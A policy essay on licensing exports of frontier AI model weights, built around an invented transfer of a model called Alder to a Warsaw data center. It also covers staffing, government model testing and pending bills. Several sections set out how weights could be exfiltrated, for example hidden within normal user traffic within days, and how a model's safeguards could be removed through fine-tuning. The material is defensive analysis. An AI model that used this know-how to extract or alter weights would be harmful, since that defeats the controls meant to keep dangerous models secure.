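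A chip's location is easier to check than a file's. BIS suggested that data centers could confirm that chips were still in the right country by measuring how quickly the chips replied to a nearby secure server. Signals take time to travel, so a very fast reply means that the chip can't be far away. A developer could use this method before sending a decryption key to make sure that the encrypted copy ran only near Warsaw. The method would not detect a decrypted copy running in another country.

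BIS also required the operator to keep weights on machines that no other organization used. For each connection, the operator had to work out the rate at which data needed to leave for legitimate purposes, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under the cap, the connection had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only answers queries, with protection against attempts to extract the model.

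Extracting one terabyte in six months takes only about 64 kilobytes a second. If each user receives 240 bytes of text a second, about 265 simultaneous users would reach that rate. With 10,000 users, legitimate traffic would match the rate needed to extract Alder's weights in about five days. A cap on outgoing data would still be useful, since an unrestricted connection could carry the file out in minutes, but a popular service sends too much data for a cap alone to protect the weights.

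Logs might help someone notice the theft during those five days. The 2025 requirements covered records of who used the model and any attempts to train it further. The Polish company could alter records it kept itself, so Alder's license should require the site to send the developer a copy of each record as soon as it is made. Hospitals would object if the logs included patients' details. The developer could record the time, account and amount of data for each request without its content, but would then be less likely to spot a customer trying to imitate the model.

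### Duties after the transfer

An outside auditor can check whether the site still follows the rules it followed on the first day. Besides the annual assessment, approved data centers in 2025 had to keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits. A yearly audit can easily miss a problem that lasts a few weeks, so the license should also allow unannounced visits. Poland would probably have to agree to visits by American officials.

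BIS's November 2026 chip rule applies a similar idea to data centers. According to the National Law Review, exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before going ahead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a change in a data center's use requires a new authorization even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. A license for Alder could similarly require new approval if the Polish company changed owners or gave a new type of customer access to the machines.

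Incident reports would need a much shorter deadline than the one BIS set for chips. In 2025 approved data centers had 30 days to report chips lost, stolen or tampered with in transit, but a file can be sent across the world in minutes. A 24-hour deadline that included suspected thefts would give the developer time to withhold keys and warn others. Under any deadline, though, a license holder can report only what it notices, and it may keep quiet if it expects to lose its license. The departments could encourage reporting by treating a prompt report more leniently than a late one.

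The last condition would limit further training. In 2025 BIS let approved data centers fine-tune a covered model with up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For Alder, that would be 1.25 × 10^26 operations, more than BIS's threshold for controlling a model. The limit might have kept a data center from building a much stronger successor, but it would not have stopped one from removing Alder's safeguards, which can take very little training.

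A better condition would let only the developer change the weights. Polish customers that wanted a specialized version could submit their training data to the developer for checking. The site could enforce this by running only software that the developer had tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues also propose this rule, although a thief with a decrypted copy could ignore it.

### What can a reviewer check?

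The table sorts the conditions by when a reviewer could check them. Conditions marked "never fully" can still be worth having, but the departments should not approve a transfer that would be safe only if the recipient obeyed them.

| Condition | When a reviewer can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of security | Before transfer | Whether the site could resist a determined government |
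| Staff vetting | Before transfer, then as staff change | Whether an approved employee is loyal |
| Keys held by the developer | Before transfer, with a test file | Whether someone can copy the weights while they are decrypted |
| Hardware that encrypts weights in use | Before transfer, then by remote attestation | Whether it resists physical attack |
| Logging and output caps | After transfer | Whether an intruder can hide in normal traffic |
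| Outside audit | After transfer | What happens between visits |
| Limits on further training | After transfer, on approved machines | What someone does with a stolen copy |
| Incident reports | Never fully | Whether there were thefts that nobody noticed or reported |
| Limits on copies and locations | Never fully | Whether other copies exist |

### The decision

Suppose the assessor finds the Warsaw site well run but says the chips could not withstand a skilled physical attack. Defense recommends denial, citing ECRA and the regulation on regional stability that supports the restored list entry. Energy and State recommend approval with conditions. At the Operating Committee, the developer offers to put the machines in a locked room that two of its own employees must open together. The chair approves one running copy and one encrypted backup, subject to the other conditions described above,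 and Defense does not appeal.

This compromise is plausible but may not be right. If Alder could substantially help with a nuclear weapon, a locked room would be poor protection, and Defense would have good reason to appeal.

The license should also give the developer only a short time to make the licensed transfers. In 2025 BIS planned to limit licenses for advanced chips to one year in most cases but left weights under its usual four-year period, which is a long time in AI. The developer will want to send improved versions of Alder to Warsaw, so with a one-year license it would have to return to the departments regularly. They could then tighten the conditions or drop those no longer needed.

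The final license has to include every agreed condition, and the departments should check that it does because BIS has removed some in the past. If the Polish company breaks a condition, BIS can revoke the license and the developer can withhold keys and updates.

The arrangements for Anthropic's models in June 2026 were much less specific. Lutnick exempted the listed partners on the grounds that "appropriate safeguards are in place", and Axios noted that he did not elaborate on Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols.

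It is easy to check whether an organization is on a list, but being on it doesn't show how well the organization protects a model. DW's account of Anthropic's later commitments mentions no deadlines or tests. Such promises may be enough between a government and a company that talk every day, but the Polish company would need to know exactly what it had to do.

### Would buyers just use open models?

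A Polish bank that finds Alder expensive or slow to arrive can download an open model and run it in its own building, with no license conditions. The American developer would lose the sale, and nobody outside the bank would see how it used the model. If enough buyers did this, strict conditions would protect weights that few people abroad were using.

American companies made a similar argument about the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*. Those warnings concerned chips and came from companies with sales to lose, so they are weak evidence about weights. But some allied governments also objected to the rule, as Morrison Foerster notes, and BIS later called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

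The objection is weaker for most of the conditions on Alder because customers would hardly notice them. A bank that uses the model gets answers whether or not there are guards outside the data center. The bank would notice a higher price, a long delay or intrusive logging, so the departments should be most careful about conditions that cause these.

Restoring the 2025 exemption for closed models no better than the best published one would also help, because conditions would then apply only to models that were ahead of the published ones. A bank that wants to summarize letters may not care about a lead of a few months, while one that wants to find flaws in its own software might care a great deal. Losing the first bank as a customer to a published model would do less harm than letting a hostile government steal Alder.

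The objection is strongest when the conditions take a long time to meet. A large American cloud company may already have a FedRAMP High certificate, while its Polish competitor might need a year to get one. Officials could shorten the wait by accepting equivalent European assessments. Otherwise, an open model might match Alder before the Warsaw site opened, and the company would have spent a year preparing to protect weights no better than those anyone could download for free.

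## Do reviewers have the expertise and time to judge a frontier model?

In the invented Warsaw case, officials had time to read a long file and knew enough about AI to judge Alder. Real officials may lack both the time and the knowledge. The part of BIS that handles licenses has barely grown since 2013, and most of the government's model testers work outside the licensing system.

### More applications, the same staff

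Export Administration, the side of BIS that reviews applications and writes the rules, had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. GAO found that BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. That is an increase from about 114 applications per position to 174. Many people in Export Administration do other work, so each licensing officer must handle more than that.

Some of the other work shrank; exporters' requests for help classifying an item, for example, fell by a third. But BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, up from 185 ten years earlier, and each addition takes research and a decision by several agencies.

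BIS as a whole grew from 403 to 585 positions. More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars, and nearly all the rest went to enforcement. About 9 percent of its positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

Nobody knows how many more people BIS needs. It last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and its officials told GAO that uncertain funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

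In July 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, asked Congress for money to hire "specialized engineers and technical experts" for Export Administration, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. He requested a much larger increase for enforcement, including 370 more positions. The request covers only BIS, so it doesn't show whether Defense, Energy and State have enough people to read the applications BIS refers to them.

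### From 38 days to more than a year

In fiscal 2023 BIS averaged 38 days per application and denied 2 percent of them, according to an August 2025 Reuters story in the Malay Mail. That average is close to the 39 days BIS and the reviewing agencies have before any dispute begins. But by the time the story ran, thousands of applications were stuck, and one American official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades.

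Reuters' sources blamed resignations, buyouts and Kessler's management. They said he had told staff to limit their contact with companies, and that it was hard to get his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. Both complaints matter for model weights, because developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and the departments can't review a case together if Commerce's staff have trouble getting approval to attend.

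A year later the US-China Business Council surveyed 31 American firms that sell to China, and 95 percent reported delays. The council's president, Sean Stein, said some cases had waited more than a year, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, an NPR report. Imran Khalid writes in the opinion piece *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) that 82 percent of the firms said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order.

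The survey is small, and the council's members want faster licenses. It also covers exports to China, where BIS has the most reason to be slow, so it is weak evidence of how long an application to export to Poland would take. Reuters reported in 2025 that BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for allies. But a Florida trade consultant told Reuters of delays for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America, so caution about China can't fully explain the delays.

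One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that Kessler screens every application himself because he fears a wrong decision. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, blamed heavy turnover and mixed signals from an administration that wants both to restrict technology and to promote trade with China. If Kessler does screen every application, extra experts at Defense or Energy would hardly shorten the wait, because each application would still have to go through him at Commerce.

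BIS responded in 2025 that it "will no longer rubber-stamp license applications that raise grave questions of national security". This is partly fair, since a 2 percent denial rate could mean that exporters were careful or that officials were lax, and speed isn't the purpose of export control. BIS has also become stricter, granting only 16 new licenses to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. But a stricter policy should produce denials, and companies mainly complain that they get no answer at all.

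According to the same annual report, BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign users in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before the export. Checking mostly after export suits machines, but weights need checks beforehand because a later visit can't rule out hidden copies. Applications to export weights would probably be rare enough that BIS could check every recipient first.

Developers release new models faster than reviewers make these decisions. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 on June 9, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. If a developer replaces its best model about every two months, a 38-day review would end before the replacement comes out, but a 90-day review would not. After a year, the developer might be six versions ahead, and freely downloadable models would probably have caught up with the one in the application.

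A review that takes too long is safer than a rushed one because the weights stay in Seattle until officials decide, but the developer and its Polish customers have to wait. BIS could shorten the wait by approving the Warsaw site once and then examining only what changed in each new version. That works only if someone can quickly determine what the new version can do.

### Who can test a model?

A licensing officer can read how many operations went into training Alder, but can't tell from that number whether the model can break into a bank's computer systems. To find out, someone has to run the model and test it on that task.

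CAISI, the part of NIST that tested Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, has the broadest experience in the civilian government of evaluating frontier models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover every frontier developer. CAISI's position is also fragile because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that establishing it in law would require legislation.

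The NSA can compare a model's cyberattack abilities with methods the government keeps secret. The obvious experts on nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department's laboratories, some of which design the weapons. If Alder produced instructions for building part of a bomb, very few people outside those laboratories could tell whether the instructions were right, and the law would keep most of those people from discussing them. In a June 5, 2026 memorandum, the President told Energy, Defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing.

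These organizations have unequal standing in license review. Energy has its own vote and can ask its laboratories for advice before voting. The NSA has no vote, but it is part of Defense, which has one. CAISI is in the weakest position because the 1995 order gives rights to departments. Unless the Operating Committee invited someone from NIST, CAISI's findings would reach it through Commerce's representative. Commerce could decide how much of CAISI's advice to share with the other departments, including any advice that weakened its own case.

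Testing is easier to staff than application review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each produced a new model every two months and each test took 30 days, there would be 30 tests a year, with two or three under way at any time. One good test of a model could serve every application involving it. The institute warns, however, that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

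### Thirty days with an unreleased model

The executive order of June 2, 2026, lets the government test models early if developers agree. The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May. It canceled the ceremony after overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The President chose 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the organizers must consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

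Under the order, developers can ask whether the NSA considers a model still in development a "covered frontier model", and can work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get it first. Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security lead the design of the program. Google, Microsoft and several other companies had already agreed in May to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

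The Congressional Research Service says developers may decline to take part in this arrangement, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order also relies on existing budgets. Outsiders can't judge how well officials have dealt with these problems, because the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it.

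The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, cites OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 as evidence. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The argument is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI, which had just seen a rival lose its best products overnight.

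The GPT-5.6 clearance took 12 days, less than a third as long as the average license review in 2023. This shows that officials can work as fast as the industry when senior people care about the answer. But nobody outside the review knows which departments took part or what standard they applied. Five senators asked in an August 3 letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) which agencies judge a model's risks, what CAISI and the NSA contribute, whether independent experts can take part, and how a company can answer the evidence against it.

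The test results could be very useful to license reviewers. If a developer took part in the testing before releasing Alder, it would already have government results when it applied to send the weights to Warsaw, and the departments wouldn't have to use their 30 days to arrange a test.

Reviewers who can't get the results from the NSA or NIST might get them from the developer. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer could include an unclassified summary of a reassuring result in its application, where Energy and State would also see it. It would probably leave out an alarming result, so reviewers should ask every applicant whether the government has tested the model, and then ask the testers for the results.

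It would be cleaner for each developer to agree, when it submits a model for testing, that the four licensing departments may see the results. That might discourage some developers from volunteering, but those that want to export weights have something to gain, because without the results reviewers would have to pause the review period and test the model from scratch.

The order covers only cyber abilities, so even with full sharing, a department worried about nuclear weapons or pathogens would need separate tests.

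### A chip rule from the Treasury

To decide whether a model can be exported, reviewers must apply policy as well as judge what the model can do, and other parts of the government have begun to write that policy. When BIS announced its November 2026 chip rule, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for coordinating security policy. WilmerHale takes the phrase as evidence that the government was split on whether to issue the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia.

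Neither Treasury nor the National Security Council votes on license applications at Commerce, so BIS's officers and the three reviewing agencies must apply a rule that others drafted, as BIS has pointedly said. Koren told NPR that BIS's leaders were already unsure of the administration's direction. Having officials apply a rule they did not write could add to this confusion, because they will find it harder to tell how it was meant to apply in an unusual case.

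The council exists to bring departments together, so a rule it directed may have had more interagency discussion than one BIS wrote alone. Treasury also has relevant experience from running sanctions. But the phrase in the announcement doesn't make clear whether Defense, Energy and State helped with the draft, and their future role is also unclear. Commerce can add countries to the rule's list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It could therefore consult only the advisor and leave out all three reviewing agencies.

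Another body is also working on standards for frontier models. In October 2026 the President created the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and the Defense Department's head of research is a vice chair, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

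The Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Six companies had already promised independent evaluations in a one-page accord with the White House in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An auditor's report on Alder would help the licensing departments, but they would probably have to request it from the developer, because the auditor works for the developer.

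### Three bills for a new regulator

Members of Congress have proposed having a new regulator judge models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create the regulator within Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do | Sponsors |
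|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Two House Democrats and one Republican |

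The FRONTIER Act would require the least from the government, because private organizations would supply most of the expertise and a Commerce Department official would license and supervise them. The version introduced in July also counted the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Export reviewers now lack a record of which companies have had weights stolen, and reports of these incidents would give them one.

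The bill's weakness is that it would give Commerce a strong power with little to guide its use. In the July version, the Secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Without binding standards, a developer would struggle to predict when it might be suspended, as Anthropic did in June. The July bill also gave a new under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticized how little the bill did to set up the office that would write them.

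Schiff's MONITOR Act would be more predictable, because every developer of an advanced model would know that it needed approval and whom to ask. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. That is a good reason to support it, since a process set in law can have deadlines and appeals. But BIS's licensing process already has both, and companies still report waiting more than a year. An approval system for models could develop the same backlog if Congress required approval without funding the staff to review applications.

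Both bills also depend on private testers, and the government would first have to find and license them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing. This favors the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would see models before developers used them, even internally. By the time Alder's developer wanted to send Alder to Poland, officials might have months of experience with it.

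The government would have to hire some of the most sought-after engineers in the country, and evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for a developer that releases a new model every two months to release nine.

None of the three would replace export review, because a model that is safe to offer through a website may still be unsafe to store in a badly guarded building. The two reviews could work well together if the new regulator tested each model once and Defense, Energy and State concentrated on the recipient. Congress would need to give those departments a right to the test results, or they would again depend on what Commerce chose to send them.

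A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would instead require testing within the Energy Department. That department votes on exports and has no responsibility for promoting trade. It is well suited to nuclear questions but less obviously suited to questions about cyberattacks, where it would need the NSA's help.

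### An AI group on the nuclear pattern

A specialist group for AI, like the existing ones for missiles and nuclear items, would be a smaller change. It could include people from CAISI, the NSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories, and invite health officials when the concern was a pathogen. CAISI's experts would then speak to all the departments directly instead of through Commerce's representative.

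The administration could probably set up the group within months, without Congress. The departments would keep their votes, and the group would gain knowledge of earlier cases, which would help reduce the kind of inconsistency seen in the Huawei decisions.

The group would need a rule for which applications to take. The nuclear and missile groups work from control lists, but model weights no longer have an entry. The administration could instead use the NSA's designation of covered frontier models, which would avoid a new argument over a threshold for training operations. That designation would miss a model that was dangerous in biology but had only ordinary hacking ability, so any reviewing agency should also be able to refer a case to the group.

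The group would, however, compete with every other AI program for the same small pool of experts. It could only advise, and if Kessler really does read every application himself, its advice might wait in the same queue as the applications. State chairs all the existing groups but has less technical knowledge of AI than Energy or Commerce, so either of those departments might make a better chair.

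A more basic objection is that the group might have almost nothing to do, because so few exports of weights need a license today. It could still be useful if BIS had to consult it before sending an is-informed letter about a model. In June, government testers could have checked over a weekend whether other models could do the tasks that had alarmed officials, as Anthropic later found they could. They could have done this before Commerce restricted the models, or soon enough afterward to shorten the 18-day dispute.
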